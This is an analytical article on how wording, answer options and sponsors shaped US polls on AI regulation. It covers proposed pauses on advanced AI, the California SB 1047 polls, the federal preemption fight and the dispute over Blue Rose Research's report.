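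All three statements favour caution, so acquiescence would push every result in the same direction. The institute did not give anyone a reversed version, such as "AI companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before they can show that they can control it". Without one, the size of the bias is unknown, but the correction from Hill and Roberts shows how large it would have to be to matter. If *d* is the percentage who would disagree with the reversed statement, the corrected estimate for the 82% result is

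(82 + *d*) / 2.

This falls below 50% only if *d* is below 18. It is hard to believe that so few people would object to companies building uncontrollable AI, so a majority would probably remain.

Similar ideas get less support in other question formats. The temporary ban would also make companies wait for proof of safety, and 63% chose it over no regulation, 19 points below the share who agreed with the statement about smarter AI. Acquiescence may explain some of that gap. The two also differ in substance, because the ban would make building such systems illegal, while the statement is only about what companies should do.

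Another problem with the 84% result is that the statement combines a claim about risk with a proposal for Congress. A voter who thinks the risk is serious but doesn't trust Congress to deal with it has no good answer. The off-switch statement is simpler, but it mentions no tradeoff and doesn't specify how the switch would work or who would control it. Asking whether companies should have to keep an off switch even if it made AI services less reliable would be a better test.

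### Why did wording matter so little in 2023?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. More than 33,700 people signed it, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The polling firm YouGov asked Americans about the idea in April, dividing them into three groups:

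| What respondents read | Support for a pause |
|---|---|
| Only the question: would they support or oppose a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development"? | 58% |
| The question and the case for a pause | 61% |
| The question, the case for a pause and a short case against it | 60% |

A difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance, since even groups of 1,000 would have to differ by more than 4 points for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A small effect would be hard to detect, but the result makes a large one unlikely.

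YouGov concluded only that wording had little effect for the versions it tested. The most likely reason is that the proposal stayed the same. All three groups considered a six-month pause on some kinds of AI, and none had to compare it with a milder policy. The word "pause" also suggests a danger, so the letter's arguments may have added little to what the bare question already brought to mind. A description could also sway fewer people, because only about a fifth of YouGov's respondents were undecided, whereas 46% in the HarrisX experiment had no opinion about the European privacy law until they read a description. A question that paired the pause with a large loss, such as delayed medical treatments, might have changed more answers.

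Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, tried a more neutral wording the same month. It worried that telling people about more than 1,000 signatories, as one YouGov version did, would create a demand effect by hinting at the expected answer. Its question instead said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly gave the opposing view of other technology leaders. In its sample of 2,444 adults, adjusted to match the population, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

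Support was 51% in the Rethink Priorities survey, 9 points lower than in YouGov's version with both sides of the argument. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral framing might explain the gap, but the two surveys also used different samples and answer options. Among people who took a side, support was 67% in the Rethink survey (51 / 76) and 74% in YouGov's (60 / 81). That still leaves a gap of 7 points, so the neutral option accounts for little of the difference. The rest could come from the wording or from the people surveyed.

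Support can also differ widely when the wording barely changes. In the same survey, Rethink asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and medical devices, and 70% said yes. Three months earlier, Monmouth University had asked almost the same question, and 55% were in favour. The 15-point gap is five times the largest difference between YouGov's three versions.

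The two surveys differed even more on whether AI would do more good than harm. In Monmouth's poll, 9% expected more good, compared with 48% in Rethink's. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people picture a hostile machine. Rethink also offered more answer options between good and harm. It suspected that public opinion was less negative than some polls suggested. Nobody has tested the two descriptions of AI on random halves of one sample, so it isn't clear how much of the 39-point gap comes from the descriptions.

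### Pauses and bans since 2023

Later surveys have asked about longer or stricter limits. In the table, support is much lower in questions with several options than in questions about a single proposal.

| Poll | Proposal | What else could people choose? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | Nothing; people rated it separately | 64% |
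| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | Develop it only once safe and controllable, or less cautious options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on more powerful AI until proven safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban | Mandatory guardrails | 21% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligent AI | Oppose the bill | 68% |
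| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slow down, or two other options | 30% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 adults wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until proven safe and controllable. That 64% combines two groups that disagree about whether superhuman AI should ever exist. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's account of the survey, puts the "never" group at 30%, which leaves 34% who would allow it once it was proven safe and controllable. For "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, 17% said never and 40% said not until it was safe. Only 5% wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible.

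Before answering, people read a description of each kind of AI. They read that superhuman AI could improve its own capabilities and outmanoeuvre human organisations, for example in a military campaign, and that supporters expected "enormous benefits" while critics warned of "extreme risks". Respondents also rated lists of possible benefits and risks. About two-thirds (67%) thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and nearly as many (66%) thought that the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to.

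Even a balanced briefing can change what people have in mind when they answer. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and only 4% picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction. The Future of Life Institute's results therefore describe what people think after considering extinction, which most of them rarely do. These answers may still be better informed than answers given with no description, since few people probably know what "superhuman AI" means.

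For the institute's other results, people rated several approaches separately, so they could support more than one. As 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% must have supported both. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because heavy regulation could follow a pause. The people who did worst on a quiz about what AI can do gave answers that are harder to explain. According to Bryson Gillette, an immediate pause was their second most popular approach, yet 39% of them supported unrestricted development. Some may have supported whatever approach they were asked about.

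The option of waiting until AI is safe also resembles the institute's own campaign. The institute organised a statement, covered in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. This doesn't make the 64% wrong, but other sponsors might have included a different middle option, such as developing superhuman AI under strict government supervision, which would probably have drawn some of the 34%.

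The Quinnipiac University Poll of 24–27 September 2026 gave 1,202 adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. In June, many voters chose the ban when guardrails weren't an option. Many of the 47% might likewise have chosen stopping if the question had left out slowing down.

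This question also shows that few of the 86% who supported independent safety standards had to accept a slowdown they didn't want, since 77% of the same sample wanted companies to slow down or stop. People who supported the standards without wanting AI to slow or stop made up between 9% (86 − 77) and 23% (100 − 77) of the sample.

The highest support for a ban comes from a question about a bill in Congress. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill, which came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligent AI, while 25% were opposed. Among Republicans, 63% were in favour.

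Voters had to accept or reject the pause and the permanent ban together, so someone who wanted only the pause could have supported the bill anyway. Support for the bill was much higher than the 30% who said in 2025 that superhuman AI should never be developed. Opposition may have grown in the year between the polls, as former employees of AI companies were publicly warning of catastrophe when Data for Progress published its results. But the 2025 survey also let people choose to wait for proof of safety, and 34% did.

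## How could polls on one California bill reach opposite results?

In August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce released a poll in which 28% of likely voters supported Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill, and 46% opposed it. A poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), finished four days before the Chamber's began, found 65% in support and 25% opposed. Opinion is very unlikely to have moved that far in four days. The two pollsters described the bill so differently that it sounded like two different laws.

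SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks, be able to shut down their models, and hire outside auditors. It would also have set up a state board to issue guidance and let California's attorney general sue violators.

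### The Chamber's question

The polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters online for the Chamber on 9–12 August. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the wording of all five questions but does not name the Chamber as the sponsor. The table compares the claims in the SB 1047 question with the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which was current during the poll.

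| What respondents read | What the bill contained |
|---|---|
| A new state agency would "determine how AI models can be developed" | A Board of Frontier Models and, under it, a Frontier Model Division. The Division would issue guidance and standards, but developers would write their own safety plans |
| "Small startup companies" might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" | Fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Models were covered if they cost over $100 million to train, or if they were large modifications of such models |
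| The fines would be for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats" | The fines would be for breaking the requirements in the law. The attorney general would have to sue, and a court would decide |
| "Some say" that "burdensome regulations" could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California | Nothing in the text can confirm or refute this, because it is a prediction |

The claim about a new agency was the most accurate. A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also called the board a new state agency. But Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division on 15 August, three days after the poll ended, as THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports. The Chamber promoted its results later that month, when the legislature was considering a different version of the bill.

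The claim about startups was the most misleading. Denise Davis of the Chamber told The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, that the question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to the passages on penalties. She was right about the size of the fines, since 10% of $100 million is $10 million and 30% is $30 million. But few people would think of a company that spends $100 million on computing for one model as a small startup. The July version also covered companies that modified someone else's covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations. If the 10²⁶ operations in the bill's main threshold cost $100 million, such a modification would cost about $30 million, which most startups still couldn't afford. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the idea that SB 1047 applied directly to startups as potentially the most widespread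 misrepresentation of the bill.

Opponents of the bill did argue that companies would leave, so it was reasonable to mention this. But a company that moved would still have been subject to SB 1047 unless it also gave up its Californian customers, because the bill covered anyone doing business in the state.

The question included no argument for the bill and did not mention safety, testing or catastrophes. Respondents were then asked for their opinion "given everything you just read". Those who had never heard of SB 1047 could not tell from the question what the bill was for.

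The previous question had already prompted respondents to think about jobs and investment. It cited experts' estimates that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs in five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the AI industry. California had about 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so 11 million more would have been an increase of around 60%. Eighty percent of respondents said leading the industry was very or somewhat important. Respondents then read that SB 1047 might take investment and jobs away.

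In the summary, Rosenblatt reports that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt the economy. None of the five questions asked about such concerns, and Bold Decision attributed to voters an argument it had supplied itself.

Wiener called the item a "push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Strictly, a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey and sent to large numbers of voters, whereas Bold Decision ran a real survey with a leading question. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect it was surprising that only 46% were opposed after reading the question, which seems fair. The Chamber gave the results to Politico's California newsletter just before the legislature's final votes and published the full wording only later.

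### The supporters' questions

The highest figure for California came from a poll that a sponsor of the bill had paid for. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that co-sponsored SB 1047, hired David Binder Research to survey 800 likely voters on 18–22 May. According to David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 77% supported a proposal with these parts:

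- Companies developing the most powerful AI systems would have to test them for safety risks before release.
- If tests showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards".
- The attorney general could hold companies accountable if they failed to do this.

All three were in the bill, so this description was factually correct, unlike the Chamber's. But it left out the fines, the audits and the new state bodies, and gave no argument against the proposal. Support rose to 82% when people read more about the provisions. Both figures are about as one-sided as the Chamber's 28%, because respondents heard from only one side.

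The bill's sponsors didn't mention this when they cited the results. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) refers to "77% of California voters favoring the bill", although the description those voters read didn't name it. The group, another co-sponsor, was announcing a national survey of 1,136 voters that used nearly the same description of the bill, and in which 80% wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

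AIPI's own three polls included opposing arguments. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reproduces the topline results of the 9 July poll, in which 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were not sure. The question came first in the survey, so no earlier question could have influenced the answers. Respondents read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. They then read supporters' arguments about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by opponents' arguments about red tape, companies leaving California and harm to small developers.

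The clause on liability made the bill sound milder than it was. Under the July version, the attorney general could sue for fines over poor safety practices before any harm had happened. According to Brookings, the August amendments restricted such lawsuits to cases where grave harm had occurred or was imminent, so the same description was more accurate by the time of AIPI's late-August poll. AIPI also left out the new state bodies. This probably made little difference, because when a later question described the Frontier Model Division, 53% supported it and 13% opposed it. The opponents' case included an accusation that supporters were "fear mongering", which may have put some people off the opponents.

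AIPI's respondents had therefore read two of the Chamber's main arguments, about small companies and about businesses leaving, and supporters of the bill still outnumbered opponents by almost three to one. The arguments alone can't have produced the Chamber's result. The Chamber's question also presented fines on startups as a fact and gave no hint of the bill's purpose, and these differences probably mattered more.

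AIPI also oversold its results. Its press release for the July poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, describes 59% support as "an overwhelming majority". Respondents couldn't "strongly" support the bill, because the only answers were support, oppose and not sure. In the same poll, 52% thought Newsom should sign the bill and 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it. More people were unsure about these questions (34% and 38%), which suggests that some of the 59% liked the description without wanting to tell politicians what to do.

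Support in AIPI's polls went from 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% in late August. After Newsom's veto, an article in The Guardian cited statewide polls as evidence that support "rose over time". For the first two polls this is doubtful, because opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, and net support hardly changed:

July: 59 − 20 = 39 points; early August: 65 − 25 = 40 points.

The share of people who were unsure fell from 22% to about 10%. Support for four separate provisions also rose by 9 or 10 points in less than four weeks. A change in who answered, or in how AIPI asked the questions, would explain this better than growing enthusiasm for SB 1047.

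The early-August poll also tested changes proposed by the AI company Anthropic. AIPI's press release *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* reports that 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before harm occurred, while 17% preferred Anthropic's approach of holding companies liable afterwards. AIPI called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the existing version. Ten days later, at Anthropic's request, Wiener weakened the power to sue before harm occurred.

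### A wording both sides accepted

In September Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, wrote new poll questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to SB 1047, describes this as the supporters' response to the Chamber's poll. AIPI said instead that it was responding to critics of earlier polls that showed support for the bill, which would include AIPI's own.

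The poll surveyed 1,018 likely voters online on 13–14 September. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the first question listed safety protocols, audits, certification, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), followed by supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The bill was supported by 62% of respondents and opposed by 25%, with majority support among Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%).

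| Poll, 2024 | Who chose the wording | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | A sponsor of the bill | 77% | – | – |
| AIPI, July | A group that favours regulation | 59% | 20% | 39 |
| AIPI, early August | A group that favours regulation | 65% | 25% | 40 |
| Bold Decision, August | An opponent of the bill | 28% | 46% | −18 |
| AIPI, late August | A group that favours regulation | 70% | – | – |
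| Colson and Ball, September | A supporter and an opponent | 62% | 25% | 37 |

Net support was 55 points higher with the agreed wording than with the Chamber's:

(62 − 25) − (28 − 46) = 37 + 18 = 55 points.

Support accounts for 34 of those points and opposition for 21. The answer options explain part of the gap, because Bold Decision offered "neutral" and 26% chose it. But even if all of them had supported the bill, support would have reached only 54%. The amendments and the passing of a month can't explain much, because the Chamber's poll and AIPI's early-August poll were 58 points apart, and both were taken before the amendments. All these polls used separate samples, so the 55 points don't measure the effect of wording as cleanly as a split-ballot experiment would. But both samples consisted of about 1,000 likely voters answering online, so wording probably explains most of the gap.

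Support was lower in two other questions that Colson and Ball agreed on. In one, people chose between fuller arguments from each side, and the opponents' argument added that AI laws should focus on current harms and that the federal government should handle long-term risks. In the other, people learned who was on each side. The supporters included most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The critics included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, and many startups and investors.

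| Agreed question | For the bill or its supporters | Against the bill or with its critics | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62% | 25% | 37 |
| Which side's arguments do you agree with more? | 54% | 28% | 26 |
| The same choice, with backers and critics named | 48% | 33% | 15 |

The bill's lead shrank by more than half, although the wording was agreed throughout. The names seem to have mattered mainly to Democrats. Between the second question and the third, the share of Democrats siding with the bill's supporters fell from 61% to 50%, while the share of Republicans went from 46% to 47%. Pelosi and Breed are prominent Democrats, and by then Musk was backing Donald Trump for president, so some Democrats may have followed the politicians they trusted. The third question also introduced new arguments, including the claim that vague requirements would hurt startups, so the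 shift can't be attributed to the names alone.

The collaboration makes it hard to dismiss majority support for SB 1047 as a product of AIPI's wording, because a critic of the bill had approved the question. It also shows that the Chamber's plurality against the bill disappears when the question describes the bill's purpose. But it doesn't establish that 62% is the true level of support. Ball worried about open-source AI and the concentration of power, and those objections went into the first question. The Chamber cared more about costs, jobs and companies leaving. If Colson had negotiated with the Chamber, they might have agreed on an equally fair question that produced less support for the bill. Two experts can also agree on a summary that voters find hard to follow, and the first agreed question took more than 100 words to explain a bill that many respondents probably knew little about.

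### Should California act or wait for Congress?

Each side also asked which government should act, and again the results seem to conflict.

| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bold Decision, August | Policies for safe AI development are best addressed at a federal level; or at a state level | Federal 51%, state 25%, don't know 24% |
| AIPI, July | California should lead on regulating AI; or should avoid harsh regulations | Lead 57%, avoid 16%, not sure 27% |
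| Colson and Ball, September | California should take the lead if Congress remains inactive; or only the federal government should regulate AI | California 47%, federal 34% |

These answers are easier to reconcile than the ones on the bill itself. Someone can think Congress is the best place to make AI policy and still want California to act if Congress does nothing. That person would choose federal action in the Chamber's poll and California in the agreed poll. The 17-point difference between the two federal shares (51 − 34) roughly indicates how many people hold this view, although the samples differ and the Chamber's respondents had just read that a state law might lead to job losses.

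Rosenblatt's memo concludes that Californians want the federal government, not California, to set AI policy. But the question asked only which level of government was best, so the answers don't show that people wanted the state to wait for federal action. For the same reason, they don't show support for preemption, a federal bar on states making their own AI rules.

AIPI's July question doesn't measure a preference for state over federal action, because it didn't mention the federal government. Its second option was also unattractive because it referred to "overly harsh regulations" that might drive companies away. Someone who wanted mild rules could object to harsh ones and still want California to lead. The agreed question is the most useful of the three, but it included an argument only for the federal option, which was that federal action would avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws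 that deterred innovation.

### The veto and later laws

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved the amended version by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His veto message, reproduced in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* by the blogger thezvi, summarises the bill as requiring safeguards "to prevent catastrophic harm" and creating a state board to oversee the development of large models. This summary is much closer to the agreed poll question than to the Chamber's, even though Newsom sided with the Chamber on the bill.

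He objected that SB 1047 set strict standards based on a model's size without considering whether companies were using the model in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". None of the polls tested this objection. CalChamber (2024) listed the veto among its major policy wins. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill, said in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office that the veto exposed a "dangerous disconnect" between the public interest and policy.

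Ball suggested after the veto that the two sides could work together on smaller pieces of the bill, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency rules. California has since taken roughly that course. In 2025 the Legislature passed SB 53, also by Wiener, and Newsom signed it. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Legislators cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost a developer at least $10 million.

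On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two more laws, both on AI auditing. One sets criteria for approving independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them, arguing that they would add to a patchwork of standards. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both.

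## How have these polls been used in policy debates?

In 2025 the technology industry told Congress that 76% of voters wanted a single national policy on AI, while its opponents reported that voters rejected a ban on state AI laws by three to one. These poll results conflict less than they seem to, because the industry's pollster never asked whether states should lose the power to make AI laws, and the three-to-one ratio excludes the quarter of voters who took no side.

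The argument was about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the ban, according to *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order*, a release from a Democrat who led the opposition. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

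### Who should make the rules?

Groups on both sides paid for polls. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy organisation, was leading a coalition of 77 groups against the ban when it surveyed 1,022 voters with the polling firm Echelon Insights. It published the results in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). TechNet, a network of technology executives, hired the polling firm Morning Consult to question 2,065 registered voters for its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025).

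*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports the results of an Institute for Family Studies survey of 763 people who had voted in 2024. The institute, a think tank on marriage and family life, asked a similar question about the defense bill in November. The same month, Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, surveyed 2,257 likely voters and published the full wording in *National AI Toplines*.

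The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university research centre, asked 1,330 adults from a probability panel a plainer question. The AI Policy Institute gave respondents three options in its June 2026 survey.

| Poll | What people could choose | Federal side | State side | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Support or oppose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill | – | 59% | – |
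| TechNet, June 2025, first answer | A single national development policy; or 50 states mandating their own | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Toscano and Bailey, June 2025 | Support or oppose the ban | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Support or oppose blocking state regulation through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | States should not be allowed to make their own AI laws; or should be | 35% | 52% | 12% |
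| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | The federal government should take the lead; or state governments should | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Bar states from regulating; let them regulate until Congress acts; let them set their own rules indefinitely | 16% | 50% until Congress acts, 20% indefinitely | 14% |

The federal side wins only when the question doesn't mention stopping the states. TechNet's respondents chose between one policy and fifty, with no way to say that they wanted both or weren't sure. The Annenberg result looks quite different, but most of the difference disappears without the people who were unsure:

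52 / (52 + 15) ≈ 78% for federal leadership.

TechNet didn't need a biased question to get a figure in the seventies, since most people with an opinion do seem to want the federal government in charge. But people can want federal leadership and still want states to add their own rules. When Demand Progress offered that option, 53% preferred a federal minimum that states could add to, while 34% preferred a single national standard that states could not go beyond. TechNet's question offered only a single national policy or fifty separate ones, so people who wanted a federal minimum would probably have picked the national policy.

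TechNet may have encouraged some respondents to choose the national policy in the belief that state laws would survive it. Before it asked for a final preference, it asked whether they agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", and 70% did.

Three of the opponents' questions tied preemption to a large, unrelated bill, so a voter could object to the method but not the policy. Demand Progress's question mentioned a bill in Congress, but not a budget or defense bill, and 35% of respondents took the federal side, compared with 18% and 19% in the two Institute for Family Studies polls. The answer options also differed, so we can't be sure the bills explain the whole gap. Voters may also have known little about the issue. The *Journal of Cyber Policy* reprinted a release in which the Institute for Family Studies said Americans were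 unaware of the ban when the House passed it.

Republican opinion on state AI laws depended on what would replace them. In the Demand Progress survey, Republicans preferred to let states make their own laws by 47% to 41%. When the alternative was a national standard, they preferred to stop states from going further by 46% to 38%. Either side could accurately quote one result and omit the other.

AIPI's three-way question is the fairest in the table, but half of its respondents chose the middle option, which lets states regulate only until Congress acts, and each side can count them as supporters. AIPI adds them to the 20% who would let states regulate indefinitely and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. Adding them instead to the 16% who would bar states from regulating now gives 66% who support preemption either now or once Congress acts. The second sum probably overstates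 support for eventual preemption. When Demand Progress asked about a federal standard with transparency rules, only 31% thought it would make sense to stop states from regulating, and 56% would still let states add to the standard.

Questions about trust can reverse the result again. Public Citizen, which opposed preemption, cited a finding that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. The Annenberg respondents chose federal leadership over state leadership by about the same ratio. Someone who distrusts Congress may still want national rules for a technology used across the country.

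### From the question to the headline

In TechNet's poll, 71% of respondents chose a national policy when first asked, and 76% did when asked again. In between, respondents answered nine questions, nearly all of which presented state laws as a problem or national rules as a solution, and Morning Consult told them that people sometimes change their minds during a survey. TechNet's press release, *New Poll*, partly disclosed this by saying that the 76% came "after hearing about options". In an article urging Congress to act, TechNet's president, Linda Moore, wrote without that qualification that 76% of voters supported a single national policy.

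The intervening questions had a small effect. In a repeat of the survey that November, TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), the share rose from 71% to 75% after an even longer series of questions. TechNet could have made nearly the same argument with the first figure, since the answer options helped its case much more than the intervening questions did.

Moore also wrote that these voters' "reasoning is simple" and that a patchwork of state laws would hamper America in the global race. TechNet was attributing to voters an argument that its own poll question had supplied. Morning Consult hadn't asked people for their reasons, only how concerned they were that "this fragmented system of AI laws" would make it harder to beat adversaries like China, and 67% were very or somewhat concerned.

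Omitting the word "national" considerably changed the meaning of another result. Respondents in both surveys judged the statement that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards" for AI. In November, 68% agreed, but TechNet's press release reported that 68% thought these authorities should not set "security standards". Hardly anyone expects a state to set national security standards, but many people might want one to require that a hospital's AI system be secure.

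The November survey also contained a split-ballot experiment, which TechNet's summary doesn't mention. About half the respondents judged the statement that individual states should not control AI development for the whole country, and 17% disagreed. The other half saw "large states like California or Texas" in place of "individual states", and 23% disagreed. If Morning Consult assigned the two versions at random, the 6-point gap is too large to attribute to chance with groups of about 1,000. Opponents of state rules often name California, yet naming two big states made people slightly less receptive to the argument.

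Opponents of preemption were just as selective. When Common Sense Media's polling asked directly about putting the ban in the budget bill, 59% were opposed. Some 81% agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but brought risks, and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That statement makes the ban sound unfair and gives no argument for it, and acquiescence would push the figure up further. When Common Sense Media and its allies delivered a petition to the Senate, *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*, they cited the "more than 4 in 5" who agreed.

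Demand Progress' press release *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* contains a worse error. It reports that 79% of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to oppose preemption. According to the topline, Demand Progress asked that question only of the 747 people who identified themselves as Democrats. The 79% seems to describe the few of them whom a different party question had classed as independents. The result was 71% for the whole group and 70% for those not classed as independents, so the "independents" were probably about a tenth of the group, or fewer than 100 people.

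Common Dreams repeated the claim in its headline, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. The headline happens to be defensible, because 52% of independents in the full sample thought Democrats should refuse to support a defense bill that blocked state AI laws. But that is a narrow majority, not the overwhelming one that 79% would be.

### Polls aimed at particular politicians

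Some sponsors are open about whom they want to influence. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, hired Public Policy Polling to survey 866 likely voters in the California district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman working on preemption. *Obernolte's Constituents Oppose Congressman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported that 56% opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 43% said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who supported doing so. Two weeks later the group published *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), with polls from the districts of Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had joined him in proposing a bill to block state laws on AI development.

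The 43% figure might worry a member of Congress, but it is hard to interpret. People who would never vote for Obernolte can still say they are less likely to, and few voters choose a representative on one issue. Demand Progress asked similar questions with Democratic leaders in mind. Half of the Democratic respondents said they would be more likely to back a primary challenger to a Democratic member who supported preemption. The question first described the bill as coming mainly from Trump and some Republicans, so it measured party loyalty as well as opinions on AI.

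AIPI describes its purpose more mildly, as providing analysis "to inform policymakers, media, and the public". It also polls where politicians are most at risk of losing. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* covers toss-up House districts and competitive Senate races, where 81% of respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation. As in AIPI's national survey, "no regulation" is a weak alternative, and the headline, that battleground voters "want AI guardrails", omits the comparison.

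A sponsor's purpose matters more than which firm runs the poll. Morning Consult used the same agree-or-disagree format for TechNet and the Tech Oversight Project, and each client got agreement with its own concerns. TechNet's respondents agreed with statements about the dangers of state laws. The Tech Oversight Project's poll followed in December 2025, three weeks after TechNet's second survey. According to the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) that the group published, 69% agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities, and 63% agreed that it would expose young people to harmful content.

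### The Blue Rose dispute

In March 2026 Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, published the report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank generally sceptical of heavy technology regulation, attacked it in *Polling as Propaganda*.

ITIF's best objection is that a trade-off question about workers favours the first of its two options. That option was to help American workers, even if this limited technology companies' profits. The other was to give the companies incentives, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". ITIF is right, because although both options mention a drawback, the drawbacks are very unequal. Most respondents lose nothing when a technology company earns less, but they could lose a job. The second drawback also mentions the companies' profits,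 which suggests greed as well as harm.

ITIF goes too far in concluding that the answers reveal "nothing about what people actually want from AI policy". The answers suggest that people would side with workers if workers' interests conflicted with company profits, which is unsurprising but still an opinion. ITIF also objects that the question assumes such a conflict, when productivity gains raise living standards over time. But every trade-off question assumes a conflict, and ITIF accepts that higher productivity eliminates some jobs. A fairer question would have included a downside of the first option that ordinary people might face, such as higher prices or fewer new jobs.

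The other objections vary in strength:

- **Loaded language.** Some 64% agreed with a message about an economy "already rigged for the elite". ITIF calls this circular, because Blue Rose presented the claim as background and then treated agreement as confirmation. If people were judging the message itself, it isn't circular, but it is open to acquiescence. By the correction from Hill and Roberts, the majority would vanish if fewer than 36% disagreed with a reversed version. Whether the language also affected later answers depends on the order of the questions, which ITIF doesn't give.
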